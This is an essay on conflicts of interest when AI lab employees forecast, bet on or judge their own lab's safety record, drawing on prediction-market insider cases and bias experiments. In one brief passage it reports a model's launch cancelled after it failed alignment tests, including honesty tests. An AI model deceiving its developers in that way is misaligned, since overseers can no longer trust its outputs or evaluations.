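# Conflicts of interest when AI lab employees forecast or judge their own lab's safety record

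## What counts as an insider judging their own lab's safety record?

A conflict of interest arises when someone whose judgement others rely on has a private interest that could distort it. Employees of AI companies have one whenever they forecast, bet on, rule on or comment on their own employer's safety. They usually know more than outsiders about what happened inside the company, and they have more to gain or lose from the conclusion. Their judgements reach the public through forecasting websites, betting markets, social media and interviews.

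A "lab" here is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An "insider" is a current employee, contractor or officer of a lab. Former employees are a separate group because the company no longer pays or supervises them, though they may still own shares and have friends there. An engineer at one lab who bets on a rival's troubles also has a conflict of interest, but a different one, because the engineer lacks inside knowledge and may well gain financially if the rival does badly.

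### Safety frameworks and safety records

A lab makes many of its promises in its safety framework, a published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and require safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI's framework has two levels. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

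Labs began publishing these documents voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The texts change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The newest of these, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

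A lab's safety record covers its incidents and whether it has followed its framework, its public promises and the law. These records are often disputed. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) that xAI had published a policy in August and then violated it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law GPT-5.3-Codex AI model watchdog claims* (2026), a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made a similar charge against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. In July 2026, two outside critics read OpenAI's framework and concluded that a model in internal use seemed to have reached Critical. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), one of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI even disputed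 this.

Labs sometimes disclose their own safety failures, as Anthropic did with those described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Whether or not the lab discloses a failure itself, most of the facts that would settle arguments about its safety record are inside the company, which is why an insider's opinion is worth having.

### From question to verdict

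Forecasters handle this kind of argument by turning it into a question with a date. Suppose someone posts this one:

> Will Lab X publicly report a breach of its own safety framework by 30 June?

The title settles very little. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, authors should define their terms, name authoritative sources, provide for edge cases and leave little room for discretion in deciding the answer. (Metaculus is a forecasting website.) Resolution criteria, the written conditions for a yes or a no, might then run as follows:

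> This question resolves Yes if Lab X publishes, after the question opens and before the end of 30 June (UTC), a statement that it failed to do something its safety framework required at the time of the failure. The statement may appear on the lab's website, in a public regulatory filing, or in an officer's on-the-record words to the press. The lab need not use the word "breach". An accusation by a watchdog, a journalist or a former employee does not count unless the lab confirms it. Otherwise, the question resolves No.

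An accusation like the Midas Project's would therefore leave the answer at No. The wording includes "at the time of the failure" because labs change their thresholds. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

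Lab X might still describe a failure in detail without saying whether its framework covered it, and then somebody has to read the framework and decide. The question also counts only reported breaches, so a lab that breaks its framework and keeps quiet gets the same No as a lab with a clean record.

On Metaculus, moderators review a draft question before it opens. Each forecaster then enters a probability and can revise it until the question closes. The site combines the entries into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and hides it at first so that early entries do not anchor later ones. Once the facts are available, a resolver (the person or body with the power to decide) declares the outcome. On most questions, only Metaculus administrators can do this. They can choose Yes or No, "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" if the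 facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. For a few exceptionally important questions, the site appoints a Resolution Council, an individual or group named in the criteria.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 20 cents is read as a 20% chance. Manifold's *FAQ* illustrates the incentive with a 50-cent share in an event whose true chance is 60%, on which the buyer can expect to make 10 cents. An insider who has seen a draft of Lab X's breach report and puts the chance of publication at 90% would expect to make 70 cents on every share bought at 20 cents. Their buying pushes up the price, which everyone watching can see. Monthly trading on the two biggest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, had reached nearly $24 billion by April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What we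 know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026).

Venues differ sharply in who resolves:

- Kalshi decides for itself, using the source named in the contract, as Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains.
- On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Others have two hours to challenge it with a bond of their own. A first challenge starts a fresh round of proposals, and a second sends the matter to a vote among holders of a crypto token, UMA.
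- On Manifold, which uses play money, whoever created the market resolves it and may use their own judgement. Moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances.

Forecasters also build up a track record, and the Brier score is a common way to measure it. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the Lab X question 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if no report appears and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if one does. Answering 50% to every question earns 0.25. The Community Prediction on Metaculus scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

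The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that isn't proper, in which a forecaster's score is the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Under that rule, someone who believes 70% does best by claiming 100%.

A proper scoring rule only weakly discourages dishonest forecasts, though. An insider who believes 20% and enters 20% can expect an average Brier score of 0.16. Entering 5% instead, to spare the lab some embarrassment, worsens the expected score to about 0.18. The insider would weigh that penalty of about 0.02 against any other stake they have in the lab.

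### What an employee has at stake

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from Dennis Thompson, who wrote about medicine in 1993. As Spevick (2003) explains in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, Thompson meant a situation where a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have too much influence on how a professional judges what should come first, such as the welfare of a patient. In 2009, an Institute of Medicine committee revised the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, so that the circumstances need only create a *risk* of undue influence. A conflict can therefore exist even if the interest sways nobody, and identifying one is not an accusation. The committee noted that doctors and researchers sometimes take offence at the term anyway, and lab employees may well do the same.

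For a forecaster, the primary interest is an accurate probability. For someone resolving a question, it is a verdict that follows the criteria. The committee's list of secondary interests covers financial gain, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family and colleagues. Most of it carries over to a lab easily:

- **Equity.** An employee with shares or options loses money if news of a breach lowers the lab's value.
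- **Career.** Promotion and references depend on people who may not welcome a harsh public verdict.
- **Friendships.** If Lab X did break its framework, a colleague probably made the mistake.
- **Belief in the mission.** This is missing from the medical list. Someone who joined a lab because they expected it to handle a dangerous technology better than its rivals has a personal reason to find its record good.

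These interests can bias insiders in different directions. An insider who bought Yes at 20 cents profits from a report of a breach, and an employee with a grievance may want one. The National Academies committee thought policies could reasonably concentrate on financial interests because they are easier to measure and regulate, but it explicitly declined to call them more corrupting than other interests. It added that even small gifts can influence decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing. How far this applies to lab staff who forecast is an empirical question.

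Confidentiality creates a separate kind of conflict. The committee distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two legitimate duties require different actions. Its example was a doctor who must keep a contagious patient's secret but also protect the people that patient might infect. An insider who knows about an unreported breach is in a similar position. If they honestly forecast 90%, they hint at the secret, but if they forecast 20%, they mislead everyone who relies on the forecast. They can avoid both problems by abstaining, but that withholds the best-informed opinion available.

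An employee might respond that people should ignore their shares and look at their results. The committee rejected the same argument from doctors because the people who depend on a decision often cannot assess it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. The argument is stronger in forecasting, where scores make results public. But public breach reports are uncommon, so a record on such questions builds up slowly. If the Lab X question resolves to No, an insider who said 5% scores 0.0025 and one who said 20% scores 0.04, but that single result cannot show which of them read the evidence better.

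### Three roles and three harms

Insiders judge their own lab when they state a probability or place a bet, resolve questions, or comment in public without deciding anything. Confidential information could get out, a private interest could skew the judgement, or someone with a stake in the outcome could resolve a question that other people's scores and money depend on.

| Role | Leaked information | Biased judgement | Control over the verdict |
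|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster or bettor | High: forecasts and trades move a public number | Yes, though scores and losses push back | Only if their job lets them cause or block the event |
| Resolver | Some: a ruling may rest on facts only staff know | Yes, wherever the criteria leave discretion | High: the ruling is the verdict |
| Commentator | Some: through hints, denials or a sudden silence | High: nobody scores a comment | Low: they can only persuade the resolver |

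The bettor's entry in the last column matters more here than it would for most subjects, because the Lab X question depends on whether one company publishes one statement, which some employee drafts and another approves. Someone who bets on a national election has only one vote among millions. Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* bar employees of a contract's source agency from trading it, along with anyone who holds material non-public information (confidential facts that would change a reasonable trader's decision) or can influence the outcome. If Kalshi listed the Lab X question and named the lab as its source, none of the lab's employees could trade it. Labs also have their own rules. OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider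 Trading*.

Commentators influence a question's resolution most when it is in dispute. Metaculus considers it good form for forecasters who join such a discussion to disclose a potential conflict of interest, and suggests a sentence stating how many points they stand to win. For an employee of Lab X, that sentence would leave out nearly all of the conflict, because they have much more at stake than points.

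One person can also hold more than one of these roles. Grugett, a founder of Manifold, has written with some pride that the company normalised letting people create a market, trade in it and then resolve it by their own judgement, which almost everyone thought was crazy at first. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a market in which two people, one of them its creator, placed ever larger orders on Yes. On such a site, an employee of Lab X could post the breach question, buy No, reassure the other traders in the comments and then decide how the question resolves.

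## What do insiders' forecasts and bets leak?

An engineer at Lab X can reveal a secret just by betting on it. Anyone who knows where the engineer works can infer from the bet what the engineer probably knows, and can calculate how much to revise their own estimate using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose an outside observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Lab X has already broken its safety framework without reporting it. The observer then sees the engineer buy Yes on the question of whether the lab will report a breach by 30 June. If there had been a breach, the engineer would have bought with probability 0.6, since they might not have heard about it or might not have dared to bet. Without a breach, they would have bought with probability 0.05, perhaps on a hunch. The observer's new estimate is

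> (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.060 / 0.105 ≈ 57%

The estimate jumps because the purchase is 12 times as likely with a breach as without one.

Declining to forecast can have nearly the same effect. A colleague who forecasts under their own name on almost every question about AI labs might want neither to lie nor to give anything away. Suppose they would skip this question with probability 0.8 if there had been a breach and 0.1 otherwise. An observer who notices the gap should then raise their probability of a breach from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%.

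| What the observer sees | Probability if there was a breach | Probability if there was none | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer buys Yes | 0.60 | 0.05 | 57% |
| The engineer does not buy | 0.40 | 0.95 | 4% |
| The colleague skips the question | 0.80 | 0.10 | 47% |
| The colleague forecasts as usual | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2% |

The table uses invented probabilities, but it shows that ordinary behaviour also reveals information. An employee avoids leaking only by acting the same way whether or not there has been a breach. Never forecasting on their own lab therefore protects a secret, but stopping in the week of an incident does not.

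All this assumes that the observer knows who is acting, and most of the leak depends on that knowledge. On Polymarket, observers usually see a wallet (a crypto account) without a name. Say there is a 10% chance that the wallet belongs to the engineer and a 90% chance that it belongs to an outsider who would buy Yes with probability 0.3 whether or not there was a breach. The purchase now has a probability of 0.33 with a breach and 0.275 without, so the observer's estimate of the chance of a breach rises only from 10% to about 12%.

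How much a forecast leaks also depends on where it is made. A trader with enough money can move a market price a long way alone, but a single forecaster barely moves a median. If eleven people forecast 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40%, the median is 18%. If the person at 10% is an insider who switches to 90%, the median rises to 20%. The same insider would leak far more by posting "I'm at 90%" in the comments.

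### The extinction statement of May 2023

The best-documented leak of this kind in AI happened on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. By then, Manifold users had been betting on the statement for ten days.

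On 20 May, a user called Quinesweeper, who knew that a statement was coming, had created three markets on whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The May market opened at 50%, and traders with no particular evidence soon bid it down to 10%. Only one user, Firstuserhere, bought Yes on the first day. He works on AI, but people on the site knew him as a keen trader and did not suspect him. His bets were worth about $3 each, and others kept pushing the price back down.

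Quinesweeper began buying on 21 May, and commenters started to speculate about inside information. Some worried instead that the creator would buy a lot of Yes shares and then resolve his own market dishonestly. Manifold promised to correct the result if he did.

Another user, Hyperion, had seen the letter, the list of signatories and the release date. He told two others on 23 May, and all three bet heavily on Yes. Firstuserhere had only a suspicion at first, and truthfully told other traders that he had no inside information. After noticing former colleagues among the buyers, he asked them privately and got the date. He then stopped commenting and kept buying, while the other traders still believed his earlier statement.

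The insiders also tried to hide what they were doing. Hyperion's group repeatedly pasted the same block of text into the comments, other users joined in, and the market became a running joke. Some traders concluded that people were buying Yes for the memes. The joke made Yes purchases more likely even if no statement existed, so each purchase was weaker evidence that one did. Several insiders also agreed not to bid above 55%, so that they could keep buying shares cheaply.

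Outsiders could infer that a statement existed, but not when it would come out. Jack, the site's top trader, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he put the chance of a statement in May at only 55%. He bet against May and for June and July, and lost a sizeable amount of play money on May.

CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. He sold his Yes shares, which visibly lowered the price, and asked Manifold whether it would delete a market at an organisation's request. Manifold answered that it had no policy of deleting markets for information-security reasons. It suggested hiding comments instead, but warned that this might attract attention. Quinesweeper hid comments, unlisted the market and removed his real name from his account. Users found this very strange and shared the link.

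Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, objected afterwards that the market had created "an unnecessary risk". An early leak could have come before CAIS had a press release or other material ready for journalists. He accepted that the market gave people a better idea of whether a letter was coming, but thought rushing the letter out would have left the public worse informed overall. Manifold, which learned only after publication that the request had come from CAIS, agreed that early news coverage could have weakened the statement. It apologised, but did not promise to delete such markets in future.

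By contrast, Katja Grace, a signatory who writes about AI, used inside knowledge of the statement's timing but leaked nothing. She had heard when it would go live, stayed up refreshing the page, and bought Yes only once it appeared. Her purchase raised the price from 59% to 92%, some 24 minutes before CAIS announced the statement on Twitter.

The secret belonged to a nonprofit, and it is unclear whether any early buyers worked at a lab. The case is good evidence of how a leak spreads and how little money it takes, but weaker evidence of how often lab employees leak information this way.

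How much of the news got out early is harder to say than it looks. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, measures a leak as the share of the price's total move that comes before the news:

> leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

If the Lab X market opened at 20 cents, stood at 60 cents just before the lab's statement and paid out $1, the score would be 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. For the extinction statement, the score is (0.59 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.54, counting from the 10% that traders first settled on, but 0.18 counting from Manifold's automatic 50%. Nechepurenko had similar difficulty on a larger scale. Of 12,708 Polymarket markets on subjects where insiders might plausibly trade, only 88 yielded a score, and only 12 of those scores held up under small changes in the assumed time of the news. Among 32 markets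 from publicly documented insider-trading episodes, 14 depended on words such as "strike" or "custody", which were too ambiguous to fix the moment of the event, as "breach" would be.

### What the OpenAI trades show

Most of the evidence about labs themselves concerns OpenAI. Early in 2026, Fidji Simo, its CEO of Applications, told staff in an internal message that an employee had been fired over prediction markets. Wired made the case public in February. According to the extract on Slashdot, OpenAI has not disclosed the person's name or the trades. This is the only confirmed case, and the others are inferred from wallet activity.

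Polymarket's trades are recorded on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each wallet bought and when. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched this record for suspicious bets about OpenAI since March 2023. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, based on factors including account age, trading history and bet size. The bets concerned the release dates of products such as Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's browser, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. Two days after the board removed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was not used to bet again.

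The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before the October 2025 browser launch, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome.

These numbers deserve some suspicion. A new account with one large bet could belong to an insider, but it could also belong to an outsider who read a rumour and signed up to bet on it. One person can open many wallets, so 60 wallets may belong to far fewer than 60 people. A fair test would also count the new wallets that bet heavily on OpenAI events and lost. Unusual Whales also has a product to promote, since it launched a tool for spotting potential insiders in partnership with Polymarket that January (Kirui, 2026, *Unusual Whales Extends Insider Radar to Prediction Markets With "Unusual Predictions"*).

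Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes a new wallet that bet $40,000 on the browser launching by the end of October and made $7,000. That works out at about 85 cents a share. Unless the bet itself had pushed up the price, other traders already thought the launch very likely, and the purchase could have raised their estimate by at most 15 percentage points. A rival tool, Insider Finder, posted the trade publicly, and its followers copied it. About 85% of the trades that Insider Finder's creator flagged and posted were winners, the same rate someone would expect from always buying at a fair price of 85 cents.

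Other reports are consistent with Unusual Whales' findings. The Information found a handful of accounts that bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. In *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, Dubach describes a different detection system that found accounts "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates. At least one of those accounts bet on nothing else.

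Bets that look like insider trading can have an innocent explanation. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on a trader whom university researchers had flagged for placing large bets on two Senate races before favourable polls came out. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, traced the linked wallets and found a long history of big, risky trades. The trader had held the bets until election day instead of cashing in when the polls appeared, and may have placed $153,000 of them ten minutes after one poll was public. Two experts who reviewed these findings thought the evidence did not strongly suggest foul play.

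Studies of all of Polymarket suggest that not every suspicious trade is like that one. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened more than 93,000 markets for bets that were unusually large, well timed, profitable and one-sided. They found over 210,000 suspicious bets, which won nearly 70% of the time and earned about $143 million, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. But the win rate is high partly because the screen selected for profitable bets.

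*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, offers a cleaner comparison. It defines a longshot as a bet of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, whether or not it won. Across Polymarket, 14% of longshots succeeded, but in markets on the military and defence, 52% did. According to the brief, this need not mean insider trading, since the public can misjudge the odds, as it did before the 2024 US presidential election. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by misjudgement alone.

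According to the brief, insider risk is highest where a small group decides on behalf of an institution, because the advisers and staff who prepare the decision also learn of it. A lab's decision to publish a breach report fits that description well. Narrow questions are also more lucrative for insiders. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks in Yemen, the average Yes price was 43 cents for windows longer than a week and 10 cents for a single day. An insider who knew the date of Lab X's report would much prefer a question about that date to one about the end of June.

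### No known trade on a safety failure

All the OpenAI bets whose subject is publicly known were about launches or personnel. There appear to be no reports of an insider betting on a lab's safety failure, or on a breach of its framework, before the news came out. The dismissed employee's trades remain undisclosed, so they could be an exception, but nothing suggests that they are.

Launches and safety events are not always separate, however. In *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that OpenAI called off the model's October release in September 2026 because it had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. An employee who had seen the results could have bet against an October release, and the trade would have looked like an ordinary bet on a launch date even though its value came entirely from a safety finding.

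The nearest parallel to a bet on Lab X's breach comes from the crypto industry. In February 2026 the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT announced that he would soon name a company whose employees he believed had traded on inside information. Polymarket let people bet on which company it would be. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Insider-Trading Bet May Have Attracted More Insiders* (2026) reports profitable, well-timed trades in that market too.

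The absence of known safety trades is weak evidence that lab employees would refuse to make them. Markets on safety questions may be too rare or too small to be worth the risk, particularly after US prosecutors indicted a soldier in April 2026 over bets on a secret operation. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes that case as the first of its kind. Most of the screens look for large trades, so they would also miss small ones.

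### Would such leaks help the public?

Some people think insiders should be free to trade. The Adam Smith Institute's *But, but, insider information is the very point of prediction markets* argues that everyone knows more about the world once private information gets into prices. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. A short online post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, applies the argument to AI. It predicts that such markets will help the public and policymakers follow what is happening inside labs, and suggests subsidising the important ones.

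One day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets had the right answer 78% of the time, against 62% for Wall Street analysts, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*. Insiders may deserve little of the credit for this accuracy. Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and attribute most of the market's accuracy to the roughly 3% that are skilled. They also flagged 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders, which moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, crypto.news reported. Those accounts were too concentrated on single events to explain the accuracy of the market as a whole. But insiders would matter a great deal in a market on one well-kept secret, such as a breach at Lab X.

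The information that insiders' bets would reveal depends on how the question resolves. Since the Lab X question counts only reported breaches, an employee who knows of one and expects the lab to publish it will buy Yes, which warns the public only a few days before the lab's report. An employee who knows that management has decided to hide a breach might instead put the chance of a report at 5%. If Yes trades at 20 cents, a No share costs 80 cents and is worth 95 cents to that employee, so they buy No. The price of Yes then falls, which reassures outsiders. Because traders profit from knowing what the lab will announce, the market is least useful as a warning when the lab is hiding something.

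Observers also learn little about a problem from a market price. Someone whose estimate rises from 10% to 57% has learned that something may have gone wrong, but not what failed, how badly, or who should act. Journalists can find out and check those details. In November 2026 Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their most advanced internal models were too powerful to release safely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) relayed the story from Polymarket's account on X, so in this case Polymarket was passing on a warning that staff had given to the press.

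These benefits are modest, and a leak can also expose something dangerous, as military markets show most clearly. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* finds that large traders and bots copy the bets of the wallets most likely to belong to insiders. Before the US bombing of Iran, two copycats followed one such wallet with bets of $200,000 and $100,000, according to Landymore's *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (2026). Foreign intelligence agencies can watch the same prices. If Lab X had found a hole in the security around its models, a price jump in a market on "security incident reported this month" could prompt attackers to start looking for it before the lab had closed it.

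Hendrycks's complaint about spoiled announcements applies only partly to labs. A lab about to publish a breach report may well need a few days to check the facts and warn the people affected. But if the lab has held the report back for months, an early leak would do some good, even though the lab can give the same reason for the delay.

Insider betting can also lead a lab to share less with its own staff, a risk that gets too little attention. A manager who suspects staff of trading on secrets can respond by sharing information with fewer people. This does little harm if the information is a launch date, but if it is a safety test result, colleagues who might have spotted an error or objected to a release never see it. Nobody seems to have measured whether labs do this. OpenAI reportedly responded to its own case by dismissing the employee and reminding other staff of the rules, neither of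 which restricts internal sharing.

On balance, insiders' bets seem to be a poor way to detect safety problems, at least while the questions resolve on labs' own announcements. If a question instead resolved on a finding by a regulator or court, someone who knew about a concealed breach would have a reason to buy Yes. However, they might wait years to be paid, and the risk of leaking security details would remain.

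## Does working at a lab bias forecasts of its safety?

An employee's forecast can rest on better information than anyone else's and still be wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose a well-informed person with nothing at stake would give a 20% chance that Lab X reports a breach of its safety framework by 30 June, and an engineer at the lab says 10%. The engineer could have got there in several ways:

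- They believe 20% and say 10%, to protect the lab or their own standing in it. This is deliberate shading.
- They believe 10%, because they wanted the lab's record to be good and went easy on the evidence that it was. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.
- They already believed 10% when they applied for the job, and people who would have said 30% never applied or have since left. This is a selection effect.
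- They believe 10% because they hear about the lab mainly from the people they sit with, none of whom has heard of a problem.

An employee who shades a forecast is being dishonest, and paying for accuracy gives them a reason to report what they believe. It does much less for an employee who honestly believes a biased forecast, because they already expect that forecast to earn the most.

### The price of a small lie

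A little algebra gives the exact cost of shading under the Brier score. If someone believes an event has probability p and reports q, their expected score is

> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports p expects to score p(1 − p). Reporting q instead raises the expected score by (p − q)². An engineer who believes 20% and reports 10% therefore expects a penalty of 0.01. The gap between answering 50% to everything and matching the Metaculus community's 2021 average is 14 times as large. Because the penalty is a square, the rule deters large distortions far better than small ones. Shading by 30 percentage points adds 0.09, while shading by five adds only 0.0025.

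The 0.01 difference is also only an average. If no report appears, which the engineer thinks is 80% likely, shading improves the engineer's score from 0.04 to 0.01. Shading hurts the score only if a report appears, when the shaded forecast scores 0.81 and the honest one would have scored 0.64.

Shading is hard to catch. If an engineer says 10% on questions where the true chance is 20%, an honest rival would have to answer about 250 of the same questions before their lead in average score was twice its standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance). An observer could do better by counting how often the engineer's "10%" events happen, but even that takes about 60 resolved questions, more than anyone is likely to see about breaches at one lab.

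Betting real money makes a biased forecast more expensive, though perhaps not enough to deter it. Suppose an employee has a $500 position in the Lab X market and $2 million in the lab's shares. They can lose at most $500 in the market, but a 1% fall in the shares would cost them $20,000, or 40 times as much. If a reassuring bet had a 1-in-40 chance of preventing that fall, the employee would break even on average despite losing the whole $500.

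For most employees, a 1-in-40 chance is far too high, because a single engineer's forecast will hardly ever move a lab's valuation by 1%. The financial incentive to shade a forecast therefore applies mainly to officers and well-known researchers whose views get into the news. Owning shares in the lab could also push an employee the other way, toward buying Yes as insurance against a breach, because Yes pays out just when the lab's shares fall. At 20 cents each, 25,000 Yes shares cost $5,000 and return a profit of $20,000 if the report appears.

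### Bias that people do not notice

A long series of experiments about a motorcycle accident suggests that bias often isn't a choice, so even a large reward for accuracy may not remove it. Each participant plays the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit. Both read the same case materials and then guess how much a judge, who read them too, awarded the plaintiff. In the earlier experiments that *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) summarises, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'.

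In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested whether people's roles caused their disagreement by varying when they learned which side they were on. People who knew their side before reading the case settled less often than those who learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same stake by the time they negotiated, so the difference came from reading the evidence with a side already in mind. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found an effect in the same direction, but a substantially smaller one. Lab employees are all in the first group's position, since they already know who employs them when they read about an incident at their lab.

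Loyalty can bias judgment even when no money is at stake. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff describe a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a contentious football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than students from the other university did. Counting a lab's breaches of its safety framework is a similar task, and these frameworks are usually vaguer than the rules of football.

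The 1997 experiment also tested a remedy. Half of the 49 pairs of business students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award and negotiating. In those pairs, the two sides' guesses differed by an average of $4,676, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

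An insider could easily copy the exercise by writing down the best reasons to think the lab has broken its framework before entering a number. It might help less than it did with the students, who may partly have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted. The students also knew all the facts of the case, whereas an insider can't list failures they don't know about.

### Private estimates, paid for accuracy

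People in a lawsuit may cling to their side because they are about to argue for it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can drop a role once they have a reason to. They put 112 participants into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each of them on the price of a fictional company. The agents first gave public advice, then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. For the private estimate, they were told to be as impartial as possible and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

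The professors had estimated $14 million. In private, the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' estimate.

The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat $9, some a share of their client's result, and some the hope of future business from the client. This made no significant difference to the private estimates. Agents on a flat fee leaned towards their client even though they gained nothing if the client did well. But with 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the sums involved were a few dollars, so it doesn't show that equity is harmless.

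A second version of the experiment paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well agents and clients knew each other. The private estimates still differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their client were somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. The most important result for prediction markets is that 57% of agents chose to bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of the estimates were that close. People will bet on a view they have talked themselves into, so an insider's willingness to bet is good evidence that they believe their forecast but much weaker evidence that the forecast is accurate.

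Experience doesn't seem to remove this bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved 29% of the company's accounts and the second 21%, although their questionnaires differed by only a few words. Neither age nor years of experience affected the answers. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use "moral seduction" to describe how conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowledge.

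An eight-point difference is modest, but the auditors' task closely resembles deciding whether a framework covered a particular failure. The auditors also had no real client to please, owned no shares, and had no colleagues who might be to blame.

### Who joins, who stays and who sits nearby

Unlike the participants in these experiments, lab employees have chosen a side, and those who stay keep choosing it. If 100 employees' forecasts for Lab X average 20% and the ten who say 50% resign, the average among the other 90 falls to just under 17%, although nobody has changed their mind.

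The closest evidence on how employees forecast their own company's performance comes from companies' internal prediction markets. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied these markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous maker of basic materials. The markets forecast more accurately than the companies' experts at all three, but prices at Google were too optimistic. Cowgill had worked at Google and helped create its markets, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

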